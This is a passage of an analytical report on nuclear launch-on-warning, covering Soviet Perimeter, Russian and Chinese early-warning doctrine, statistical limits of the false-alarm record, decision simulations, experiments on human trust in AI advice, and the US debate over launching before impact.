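*p* is the chance that the warning is true, *s* is the chance that retaliation will happen if the leader waits, *V* is the value the leader places on retaliating, and *C* is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Suppose the leader gives *V* and *C* equal weight. If waiting leaves a 20 percent chance of retaliation, launching makes sense once the leader is 56 percent sure of the attack. If waiting leaves a 90 percent chance, the leader needs to be 91 percent sure. A leader who feared a mistaken war more than a failure to retaliate would want more certainty in both cases.

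Soviet planners seem to have thought that enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. In one document that Podvig cites, the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile missile launchers to survive, but estimated that those could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Perimeter addressed the remaining danger that nobody would be alive to give the order.

The argument is untested, because there is no known case in which someone held off launching because of Perimeter. Podvig found no sign that the leaders were about to launch during the 1983 or 1995 alarms. People who worked on such systems also have a reason to describe them as safe.

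The main objection to Perimeter is that it adds a new way to start a nuclear war. If leaders sent the preliminary command during a false alarm, they would remove one of the safeguards against a mistaken launch by the reserve post.

The other safeguards could fail together. If three independent conditions each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being met by mistake in a given year, all three would be met by mistake about once in a billion years. If a single accident could satisfy two of them, that would happen about once in a million years. An accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow would satisfy two, because it would set off the sensors and silence the leadership at the same time.

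Soviet leaders might have chosen not to launch after a single explosion, but Perimeter would take over only when they were gone, leaving the officers in the reserve post to decide whether to launch. Those officers might also mistake a communications failure for the loss of the leadership. Such failures happen in peacetime. In 2010 the US Air Force briefly lost contact with 50 of its missiles.

Designers of the Soviet command system aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Nobody can confirm from a few decades of experience that they achieved such a low probability. The goal also did not cover an officer who launched because Perimeter's conditions had been met by mistake, since that officer would have been acting with authority.

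Perimeter could restrain Soviet leaders even while it was secret, but it could discourage an American strike on Moscow only if American leaders knew that killing the Soviet leadership would not prevent retaliation. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States.

Perimeter is easiest to defend if people at the reserve post were free to refuse to launch, because leaders could then wait before launching without leaving the decision to a machine. The objections apply most strongly to the automatic mode, which Soviet leaders had good reason not to adopt.

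### What Russian doctrine allows

Russia's published doctrine now allows a launch before any warhead lands. In 2020 its conditions for using nuclear weapons included the "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. In November 2024 Russia added reliable data on a massive launch of "air and space attack means," which include aircraft and cruise missiles. Podvig points out that the doctrine does not explicitly require either kind of attack to be nuclear.

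The word "reliable" offers limited protection. In 1995 the radar's data were reliable in the ordinary sense, because a large rocket had taken off from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, but the crew did not know what the rocket was. In 1983 the warning computer gave its highest reliability rating to launches that had not happened.

The doctrine permits a launch on warning but does not require one. Podvig thinks Russia may have published the wording partly to keep an attacker uncertain. It is unclear how far the command procedure has changed to match. Most of the reasons that led the Soviet Union to plan on waiting still apply, so he suspects the basic procedure has not changed. But Russia has the technical ability to launch on warning, and Podvig has no doubt that relying on it would make false alarms more dangerous.

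Lack of time is a weaker justification for the 2024 addition. A subsonic cruise missile needs more than an hour to fly 1,000 kilometers, so leaders would often have longer to check a report of an air attack than a report of ballistic missiles. But the report of an air attack might be harder to interpret, because bombers also take off for exercises and conventional missions.

In February 2025, Podvig judged that hostility between the United States and Russia was more intense than at any time since the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Officers who dismissed alarms in 1983 and 1995 could reason that an attack out of nowhere was unlikely. That reasoning is weaker during the war in Ukraine, where Podvig notes that Russia has used the risk of escalation as a tool.

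### China's early-warning counterstrike

"Early-warning counterstrike" is the American translation of a Chinese military term for something close to launch on warning. The Pentagon's annual report on China's military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), concludes that China probably made progress toward this capability in 2024 and will keep refining it for the rest of the decade.

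The Pentagon reports that Chinese infrared satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command center within three to four minutes. These times are nearly as short as the American ones in Blair's timeline. China probably added two warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) lists three earlier ones, along with large radars at five sites that can detect missiles thousands of kilometers away. Russia has also offered help, and according to Baev (2026), Vladimir Putin named China's early-warning system as an area for cooperation in 2019.

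China also needs missiles that can launch quickly. The Pentagon believes China has loaded solid-fuel ICBMs into more than 100 silos in three new fields. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, puts that at about a third of the silos there. In December 2024, China launched several ICBMs in quick succession from a training center, as it would have to do in an early-warning counterstrike. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China now has everything it needs for a rudimentary early-warning counterstrike, including nuclear forces on alert.

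However, a loaded silo may contain a missile without a warhead. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads. Kristensen (2026) thinks that most are normally in storage and that only about 34 may have been on missiles in January 2026, some possibly on submarines, but he stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, storing warheads separately from missiles would delay retaliation by hours or possibly days. China can probably detect an attack within minutes, but if Kristensen is right, it could launch only a small part of its force before the attack arrived.

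China could install more warheads during a crisis, but an adversary might notice and take it as preparation for a first strike. Mechanical problems could also cause delays. The Pentagon links corruption in Chinese weapons procurement to silo lids that did not work properly.

### How long China's leaders would have

Nobody outside China knows how long its leaders would need to confer or its crews to fire. If sending the order and launching took ten minutes, as in Blair's American timeline, the time left for everything else after a four-minute alert would be:

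**ICBM attack: 30 − 4 − 10 = 16 minutes**

**SLBM attack with a 15-minute flight: 15 − 4 − 10 = 1 minute**

In the remaining time, officials would have to assess the attack and find and brief the leaders, who would then have to decide. Cheng quotes an estimate by Kristensen that the posture would allow only "a couple of minutes of deliberation before impact." That estimate seems reasonable for an ICBM attack if officials needed most of the 16 minutes to confirm the warning and assemble the leaders. If the attack came from nearby submarines, China would have almost no time unless it could launch much faster than the United States.

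Centralized control could use up more of those minutes. China's government describes its nuclear command as highly centralized, with units acting strictly on orders from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, which Xi Jinping heads. Cheng doubts that Xi would authorize officers in advance to launch, partly because of concerns about the military's reliability. Withholding that authority would reduce the risk of an unauthorized launch, but any delay in reaching Xi would leave less time to decide.

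Analysts disagree about how well China is protected against false alarms. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably lacks dual phenomenology, a requirement that two kinds of sensor agree before a launch. The Pentagon thinks China's radars can probably confirm what its satellites detect. Both could be right, because China could have both kinds of sensor without requiring them to agree. Richter and Tom expect China to rely on better technology, including AI, instead of rules that would slow its reaction. They also think fully automated retaliation is unlikely.

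China's warning crews may also have less experience with their system's mistakes. Podvig lists the poor reliability of Soviet equipment among the factors that reduced the danger, because operators had learned to distrust it. A newer system might produce fewer false alarms, but officers who had rarely seen a false alarm might be quicker to believe one.

### What China says about launching early

China has not confirmed that it is adopting this posture, and its official and military statements conflict. Cheng discusses most of them, and Kulacki's *China Rejects Policy of Nuclear Launch on Warning of an Incoming Attack* (2019) describes a speech by the Foreign Ministry's arms control chief.

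| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Academy of Military Science | China can launch after confirming an enemy nuclear launch and before the warheads explode |
| 2015 | Defense white paper | China will "improve strategic early warning" |
| October 2019 | Fu Cong, Foreign Ministry | All nuclear-armed states should abandon launch on warning |
| 2020 | Academy of Military Science | No mention of early-warning counterstrike, but missile forces should be on fairly high alert and launch soon after an order |
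| November 2025 | Arms control white paper | China is improving its early warning and rapid response, and will not use nuclear weapons first |

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, also commits China to "striking only after being attacked." Liang notes that the paper does not confirm the Pentagon's claim about launching before impact. When reporters asked in December 2025 about the loaded silos, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson did not address the details and accused the United States of looking for a pretext to upgrade its own arsenal, according to The Edge Singapore.

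The statements conflict over what counts as being attacked. In the 2013 military text, an early launch is consistent with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, because the enemy has already fired, but Fu Cong has said that launch on warning would violate the promise. The military argument holds only if the warning is correct. If China launched on a false alarm, it would have used nuclear weapons first while believing it was keeping its promise.

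The military text requires China to be sure that the enemy has launched nuclear missiles, but the satellites and radars that track a missile don't show whether its warhead is nuclear. Cheng warns that China might mistake a conventional missile strike for a nuclear one. That risk would be greatest in a war over Taiwan, when American missiles might be flying toward Chinese bases.

### What changes with a third state

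Supporters of an early-warning counterstrike can argue that it might discourage a first strike on China's silos. Cheng expects that it would make the United States less confident of destroying China's nuclear forces without suffering massive retaliation. But China also has missiles on trucks and submarines, which can make retaliation more certain without forcing its leaders to decide before impact.

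Another warning system also adds a source of false alarms. If each country's system had a 1 percent chance of a serious false alarm in a given year, adding a third country would raise the chance of at least one from about 2 percent to 3 percent. The increase is modest as long as a false alarm in one country doesn't affect the others.

The larger danger is that one country could launch a missile by mistake and set off a real warning in another. An American ICBM flying from Montana to the silo fields in northwestern China would pass near the North Pole and over Siberia. Russian radars would detect it coming toward Russia, and Russian leaders might have only minutes to establish that it was headed for China. A Chinese missile launched at Montana by mistake would cross much of the same territory in the other direction. When China planned to wait hours or days before retaliating, it would probably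 have discovered a false alarm before launching.

Advance notice can prevent some of these mistakes, as it should have done in 1995. China and Russia have agreed to notify each other of some missile launches. China also told the United States and several other countries, though not Japan or the Philippines, before it fired an ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024. But China has no regular notification arrangement with the United States, and the Pentagon reports that China suspended bilateral arms control talks in April 2024. In July 2026 China fired a submarine-launched missile more than 7,200 kilometers into the Pacific, its first full-range test of that missile, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues.

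## How people judge warnings against a clock

All the known false alarms ended without a nuclear launch, but that is only weak evidence that people are good at recognizing them. The record puts an upper limit on how often people could be failing, and for the most serious alarms that limit is very high. Experiments provide some of the missing evidence, and so does a case from 1988 in which a warship's crew had minutes to judge a warning and got it wrong.

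### What a clean record can prove

The counts that Hart and Goldwater collected for 1979 and the first half of 1980 allow a rough calculation. In those 18 months, American command posts held 147 conferences on possible threats, and none ended in a nuclear launch. Suppose each conference had the same chance, *p*, of ending in a mistaken launch. The chance of 147 conferences in a row without one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 147 times. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

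**(1 − p)^147 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/147) ≈ 2 percent**

Only four alarms in that period reached a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers. For those the same calculation gives:

**(1 − p)^4 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53 percent**

Officers who decided each of the four by tossing a coin would have had a 1 in 16 chance of the same clean record.

At about 100 conferences a year, even the 2 percent bound would allow two mistaken launches a year. The true rate must be far lower, because nobody has launched in the decades since, but estimating it would require conference counts for those years too. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conferences without a failure, or three centuries at the pace of 1979 and 1980.

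The calculation assumes that the conferences were independent and similar in difficulty, but both assumptions are weak. The same officers followed the same checklists each time, so a flaw in a checklist could have affected many conferences at once. Most of the 147 were probably easy cases, which provide little evidence of how the officers would handle a convincing false attack.

The four serious cases also differed considerably from one another. In March 1980 the Soviet Union really had launched missiles. On June 3 the duty officer called the higher conference to end an alarm that NORAD had already judged false. Excluding those two leaves only two cases, a falling rocket body and a simulated attack.

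| What counts as a test | Number without a launch | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences on possible threats | 147 | 2 percent |
| The same, if they amount to only 30 independent tests | 30 | 10 percent |
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 | 53 percent |
| The same, without March and June 1980 | 2 | 78 percent |
| Missile attack conferences, which include the president | 0 | 100 percent |

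The bounds also depend on counting only a launch as a failure. If sending up aircraft because of a false warning also counts, the record has at least two failures instead of none, since aircraft took off during both the November 1979 and the June 3 alarms.

If a false alarm had led to an all-out nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study false alarms, and counting more of them would not solve this problem. Officers who fail at one serious alarm in four would have a 32 percent chance of getting through four alarms without a disaster, while officers who fail at one in a thousand would have a 99.6 percent chance. A clean record would normally favor the more careful officers by about three to one. But if every failure would have killed the historians too, any surviving historian will find a clean record, whichever kind of officer was on duty.

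This survivorship problem is weaker for smaller disasters. Many people would have survived a single mistaken missile launch, so the absence of one is real evidence. Secrecy also creates ordinary selection bias, because governments have little reason to publicize the alarms their officers handled worst.

The last row of the table matters most for launch on warning. The American record includes cases of duty officers and commanders judging an apparent attack, but none of a president doing so. Any evidence about a president's decision has to come from simulations.

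### Presidents in virtual reality

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at a peace research institute in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit. The participant takes the oath as president and soon learns of an incoming nuclear attack. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes how an alarm sounds, an officer leads the president to a secure facility, and a digital clock starts counting down from 15 minutes. Strategic Command then tells the president to decide before time runs out.

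ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a reprinted account by a reporter who tried the simulation, adds that the advisers offer three options and suggest delegating launch authority to the vice president in case the president dies. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the codes needed to order a launch, so participants never see the result of their choice.

*Inside the Nuclear Decision* (Riles), a 2026 interview with Weiner, gives the time to decide as seven minutes. This is probably consistent with the 15-minute figure, since the evacuation and briefing would use up part of that time. Blair's estimate for a real president is also seven minutes.

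According to Princeton SGS, the university program that helped design the simulation, the researchers collected data between September and December 2021. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. CISAC's *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024), an announcement of a talk by Weiner at Stanford, describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations. Weiner and Kütt's *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025), their data deposit, records that the researchers kept transcripts of what people did in the simulation and interviewed them afterward.

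Most participants launched. Kütt told the reporter in 2021 that most people so far had chosen an escalatory option from the three available, and that "only very few decided not to respond." Riles puts the share who launched at two-thirds, and notes that people launched even when told the warning was uncertain or might be false.

The two accounts don't match very well, since a third of the participants is more than "very few." Kütt may have been describing an early group, and Riles may have included later ones. Neither account breaks the launches down among the three options. A result of two-thirds would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points with 60 participants and about 21 points with 20.

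If presidents behaved like these volunteers, a false alarm that reached the president would lead to a launch about two times in three. Nearly all the protection would then have to come from the people who stop false alarms before they reach the president. But there are good reasons not to apply the result directly to a president.

The participants were volunteers who knew that nobody would die. Some may have launched to see what would happen, or because choosing one of the three options seemed to be the task. Most had presumably never been responsible for a military decision. Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, helped fund the project and design the simulation. A team that wanted to defend the current procedure might have written the advisers' lines differently, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

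However, real presidents would have some of the same handicaps. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to advise a president had barely rehearsed the procedure, and a president could be nearly as new to it as a student in the simulation. Real fear might make a president more cautious than a volunteer or more eager to retaliate, and the simulation cannot show which.

Richard Burt, who led American negotiators in arms talks with the Soviet Union, said that people "come out a changed person." His reaction suggests that the simulation is convincing, which helps answer the common objection that laboratory studies are artificial. It doesn't show whether the clock caused the launches. To test that, researchers would need to give a comparable group the same warning and options but an hour to decide. If two-thirds of that group also launched, the deadline would not be the main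 problem.

Weiner's explanation, as Riles reports it, has more to do with habits of thought. Under pressure, people fell back on language they had learned and tried to protect military assets instead of human lives. Both the simulation and the real procedure encourage this by making the survival of the ICBMs the reason for the deadline.

### How the list of options changes the choice

Weiner also suspected that people launched partly because nobody had offered them the choice not to. She tested this in a survey experiment, which Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* described in August 2025. Some participants chose among nuclear options that would kill different numbers of people, while others saw the same list plus an explicit option not to launch. More participants declined to launch when the list included that option.

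Many of those who declined seem to have come from the group that would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that this group had wanted to hold back but had not thought of rejecting the whole list. She wants any briefing to give the option of not launching as much visual and spoken emphasis as the others. The article gives no percentages, so it is hard to tell how much this would help, but it would take very little effort and only a few seconds of the briefing.

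A larger set of experiments tested a different effect of the list. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was going to win. Respondents could choose to continue the war and lose American troops, or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. The stated troop losses ranged from 100 to 40,000, and one version gave no number. Half the respondents read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half read 2 million.

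Later in the survey, everyone saw both strikes and the ground war together. According to Scientific American, more people then chose the strike that would kill 100,000, including many who had earlier rejected a nuclear strike. The smaller strike looked moderate next to one that would kill 2 million. This is known as the decoy effect, which shops also use when they put an overpriced product next to the one they want to sell.

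This test has a weakness, because everyone answered the three-way question second. Some people may have changed their minds because they had thought about the war for longer, or because the question described the two targets as a revised military plan. Weiner's experiment had a different design but a similar result, which makes it more likely that the list itself matters.

How a briefing presents deaths can also affect the choice. Support for a strike was higher when it cut expected American troop deaths from 8,000 to zero than when it cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save 8,000 lives. The head of Strategic Command, who briefs the president on expected deaths, could therefore influence the decision without recommending anything.

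The researchers also counted how many of eight punitive views, such as support for the death penalty, each person held. Each of the eight predicted support for nuclear strikes. Scientific American reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose a strike in every version. A survey averages these differences out, but the American procedure leaves the decision to the president alone, so the result of a real alarm could depend heavily on who is president.

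The Iran survey is only indirect evidence about launch on warning. Its respondents decided whether to use nuclear weapons first in a conventional war. They had no report of incoming missiles to evaluate, and the scenario gave them no deadline. Still, the survey suggests that some of the errors people make in simulations would remain if presidents had more time.

### Trusting a machine's advice

Unlike a president, a duty officer must decide whether to believe what a computer reports. An officer who believed a false alarm would be giving the machine's output too much weight, which psychologists call automation bias. Dismissing a correct warning would be an example of algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's output when it deserves trust.

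Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They completed five practice rounds, then ten scored rounds with a limit of either 10 or 7 seconds per round. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had been tested extensively or was still in testing.

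People switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their knowledge of AI and experience with it. It was about 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

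The main measure was how often people switched their answers after the system's advice, which is the right choice when the first answer was wrong and the advice was good. The pattern fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people too trusting, but the switching rates alone don't establish that the people who switched most also made the most errors.

The effect of time is even harder to isolate. When the advice came from AI, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had shorter time limits and pictures that hid more of the aircraft, and they always came after the easier ones, so some of the increase may come from poor visibility or tiredness. Horowitz and Kahn treated the effect of time pressure as well established by earlier research and did not set out to measure it.

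In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
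| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9 percent | 9.0 percent |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 44.4 percent | 45.1 percent |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, which is how a careful user should behave. The public hardly distinguished between the two sources.

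Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the difference. That is plausible, but the groups differed in other ways. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only crudely. The public also took the test in 2022, before many people had used an AI chatbot, while the cadets took it in 2025.

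The high rate of rejecting correct advice may be partly due to how the researchers counted trials. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, would produce about 1,580 trials with advice, whether or not the AI disagreed. The reported count is 1,592, so it seems to include people who already agreed with the AI. Some of those recorded as rejecting correct advice may have started with the correct answer and kept it. The result for wrong advice is more trustworthy because it depends on people who changed their answers.

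Conditions in both experiments were far from those in a warning center. The AI's advice was wrong about half the time and participants saw a new picture every few seconds, whereas a warning officer may watch a system for years without seeing a convincing sign of an attack. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. This supports Podvig's view that Soviet operators learned to be skeptical because their equipment was unreliable.

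Military crews have made both kinds of mistake. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and killed three people. An automated system made the first error, and the crews usually relied on its automatic settings. In 1988, a different crew failed to use better information that was on its screens.

### Iran Air Flight 655

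On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Iran Air Flight 655 had taken off on a short scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport Iranian military aircraft also used. The *Vincennes* detected it almost immediately and fired two missiles about seven minutes after takeoff. According to the American military investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had a little under four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

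The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the crew knew Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. An operator reported a transponder signal associated with those fighters. The crew then came to believe an F-14 was descending toward the ship and gaining speed. They radioed repeated warnings and heard no reply, but most went out on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor.

The ship's recordings contradicted the crew's reports. The aircraft was climbing throughout, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. Investigators thought the military signal had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the equipment pointed at the airport instead of following the airliner.

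Fogarty's investigation concluded that stress and a fixed expectation had distorted how the crew read the data. After the report of an F-14 signal, some of the crew unconsciously made new information fit the attack they expected. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment." An officer who expected a descending fighter reported falling altitudes while the displays showed the plane climbing. The captain, busy with the gunboats, relied on those reports.

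Kahn and colleagues give the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The investigation suggests a less deliberate failure, because Aegis had recorded the right altitude and transponder code, but people still had to read those data and draw the conclusion. The error began when the crew put too much trust in another signal from their equipment, which supposedly came from an F-14. Telling the crew to trust the machine either more or less would not have solved the problem, because someone still needed to check the altitude again.

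A simple calculation shows how much depended on the false reports. If the captain gave every life equal weight, firing made sense only if:

**chance of an attack × deaths from waiting > chance of an airliner × 290**

The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. If the captain expected a similar loss, the chance of an attack had to be above 89 percent to justify firing. If he expected to lose the ship and its entire crew of about 350, a 45 percent chance was enough. A captain who believed that a fighter was diving at the ship could easily have been surer than that. Correct altitude reports would have made such confidence very hard to justify.

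Petrov also had only minutes, but he expected a real attack to be massive, and the warning showed five missiles. The *Vincennes* crew expected one or two aircraft from Bandar Abbas during a battle, and one aircraft appeared. Both relied on expectations to interpret uncertain evidence, and these happened to count against the alarm in Petrov's case and in favor of it in the crew's.

Training prepared Petrov and the crew of the *Vincennes* for different mistakes. Petrov was an engineer who knew the warning software and how it might fail. The crew had trained to defend the ship against an air attack, and the attack on the *Stark* had shown what could happen if they reacted too slowly. Training may be one reason the West Point cadets accepted bad advice less often in a quiet test, but it can also lead people to fit the evidence to a story they already have in mind.

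The two cases differed most in the risk of waiting. An aircraft attacking the *Vincennes* could have fired before the crew had another chance to respond, and the captain could order the missiles launched on his own authority. Petrov could not launch anything, and if he wrongly called a real attack false, Soviet radars and higher command posts could still have caught the mistake. That made it safer for him to doubt the warning.

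An American president deciding whether to launch the ICBMs would share some of the captain's problems. The president would depend on other people's readings of the data and would hear that waiting could mean losing the missiles. But the submarines would survive the wait and could still retaliate, whereas the captain believed that the ship was under attack and that only firing first could protect it.

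## The dispute over launching before impact, and proposals for more time

If American submarines can retaliate after an attack, a president may not need the option of firing ICBMs before the first warhead lands. American officials argued about this for two decades before launch under attack entered the nuclear war plan in October 1979. Defenders of the option think it helps deter a deliberate attack, while critics think it makes an accidental war more likely and have proposed several ways to give a president more time.

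### How the United States acquired the option

Records collected by the National Security Archive show that officials discussed launching before impact when the United States still had no system that could warn of missiles. In 1958 Robert Fearey, a State Department official, considered when Washington could consult Britain before using nuclear weapons. If sensors detected an incoming attack, he thought "there might be time" to discuss whether the warning was accurate. A year later Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors could give enough warning to fire American missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them.

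Gerard Smith, who directed policy planning at the State Department, questioned why NATO's missiles had to be ready to fire within minutes of a warning if they were supposed to survive an attack. The National Security Council planners who worried about "irrecallable" missiles also doubted that the new radars would give early warning with high confidence, and they considered it essential not to launch such missiles on a false alarm.

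General Bernard Schriever, who ran weapons development for the Air Force, told Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, that warning satellites would make launch on warning possible. A witness recalled that McNamara was "furious" and replied that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. The story rests on that witness's later recollection, but it fits McNamara's decision in August 1962 not to deploy the satellites, which he made partly because hardened silos made early warning less important.

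Interest in launching on warning grew as Soviet missiles became a greater threat to U.S. silos. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command worried that the Soviets might explode submarine-launched missiles above the silos to keep the ICBMs from launching. They called firing on warning "the best military answer" but thought it politically unacceptable. The Nixon White House wanted to dismiss the idea as "dangerous and irresponsible." One of its analysts reported that half of the initial warnings from one type of radar were false, although the new satellites might produce only one false alarm a year.

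In 1970 Harold Brown, then a delegate to arms talks with the Soviet Union and later Carter's secretary of defense, argued that the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would help deter an attack on the silos by making it "relatively risky and unattractive." He wanted the capability but not necessarily a doctrine of using it. Paul Nitze, a fellow delegate, thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, though he accepted that vulnerable silos might force the United States into it.

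By 1975 senior officials preferred to leave the Soviet Union unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. Brent Scowcroft, Ford's national security adviser, told colleagues it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational." The Air Force planned to demonstrate the capability by launching a Minuteman missile from California in response to a satellite warning, but the deputy secretary of defense canceled the test.

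A Defense Department study for the Carter administration in 1978 found that the option to launch before impact might strengthen deterrence but was a poor way to protect the ICBMs. A president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, the analysts wrote, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." The department nevertheless adopted the option as an interim measure until the ICBMs became less vulnerable. The first version used only Minuteman missiles.

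William Odom, the military assistant who listened in on NORAD's conferences, urged Brzezinski that autumn to have the option canceled. He thought the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the ICBMs were under attack. The plan also aimed many of the missiles at Soviet silos that would already be empty. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the explosions from the first strike could destroy the warheads that followed. According to the National Security Archive, his memo probably went no further than Brzezinski.

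A few weeks later, the false alarm of November 1979 weakened Odom's first objection, because satellites and radars helped officers see that NORAD's screens were wrong. But recognizing that a computer is showing a false attack is easier than being sure, within minutes, that a real one is under way and where it is heading. Better sensors could not resolve his objection about empty silos, because it did not depend on the quality of the warning.

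In 1981 a Pentagon report concluded that an attempt to launch before impact would probably fail. In one of its scenarios, Soviet submarine-launched missiles began hitting the American command system 3.5 minutes after the first one left the water, and no combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to get a launch order out. That year President Reagan signed a directive that committed the United States not "to rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner." It also required the United States to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it would respond. Only the bombers, which can turn back, had to be ready to take off on warning.

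Reagan's policy was close to what Brown had wanted in 1970, a capability without a commitment to use it. During the 1980s, planners expanded the option to include bombers and submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

### The case for keeping it

Chambers and colleagues give the fullest recent defense of the option in their study for the Institute for Defense Analyses. They argue mainly that it complicates an attacker's plan. If Russia knew the ICBMs would stay in their silos, it could expect to destroy most of them, along with the bases for bombers and submarines. Its leaders might then hope the United States would give in instead of retaliating with what was left. Russia could not count on either result if the ICBMs might launch before its warheads arrived.

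A president who has the option to launch before impact also doesn't have to use it. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar argument, that a president can wait for more information and would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out Russian attack.

Chambers and colleagues consider a massive launch against a nonexistent attack extremely unlikely. They point out that people recognized every past false warning as false before the president had to make a decision, and that safeguards have improved since then. They worry more about a hurried decision during a real war. A president might misread a limited nuclear strike and respond too strongly, or fail to act in time when acting would have helped.

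The record of false warnings is the weakest part of this case because few of the alarms were serious and none forced a president to decide whether to launch.

The other two arguments also conflict somewhat. The more certain Russia is that a president would wait, the less the option deters it. Scowcroft would answer, reasonably, that deterrence needs only uncertainty. But that uncertainty requires a real possibility that a president would launch within minutes, and that possibility also exists during a false alarm.

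### The case against it

Critics argue that the option lets a false alarm start a nuclear war. As the Congressional Research Service summarizes their view, a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait, and would have better information by the time a launch was possible. Blair, who became the most persistent critic, told the National Security Archive that he had practiced launching on warning a hundred times as a Minuteman officer in the early 1970s.

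Some presidents have shared these worries. As a candidate, George W. Bush said that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks" of an accidental or unauthorized launch. Barack Obama called for reducing the role of launch under attack. Neither changed the alert posture, perhaps to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

Critics can also argue that the option to launch before impact is least likely to work when a president would most want it. The Pentagon found in 1981 that a surprise attack by nearby submarines might leave no time for a decision. The option is more useful against an attack by ICBMs alone, but an attacker planning to destroy the American arsenal would have little reason to hold back its submarines.

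### What waiting would cost if the submarines survive

The two sides disagree partly because they consider different moments. Once a warning has arrived, either deterrence has failed or the warning is false, so the important question is what a president would lose by waiting.

If the United States waited for impact before launching, it could lose up to a quarter of its deployed warheads. Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, counts 450 active silos, and each missile normally carries one warhead. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) puts the number of warheads the United States could deliver promptly at about 1,800. An attack might also destroy bombers on the ground and submarines in port, but launching the ICBMs would not save those. Submarines at sea could still retaliate.

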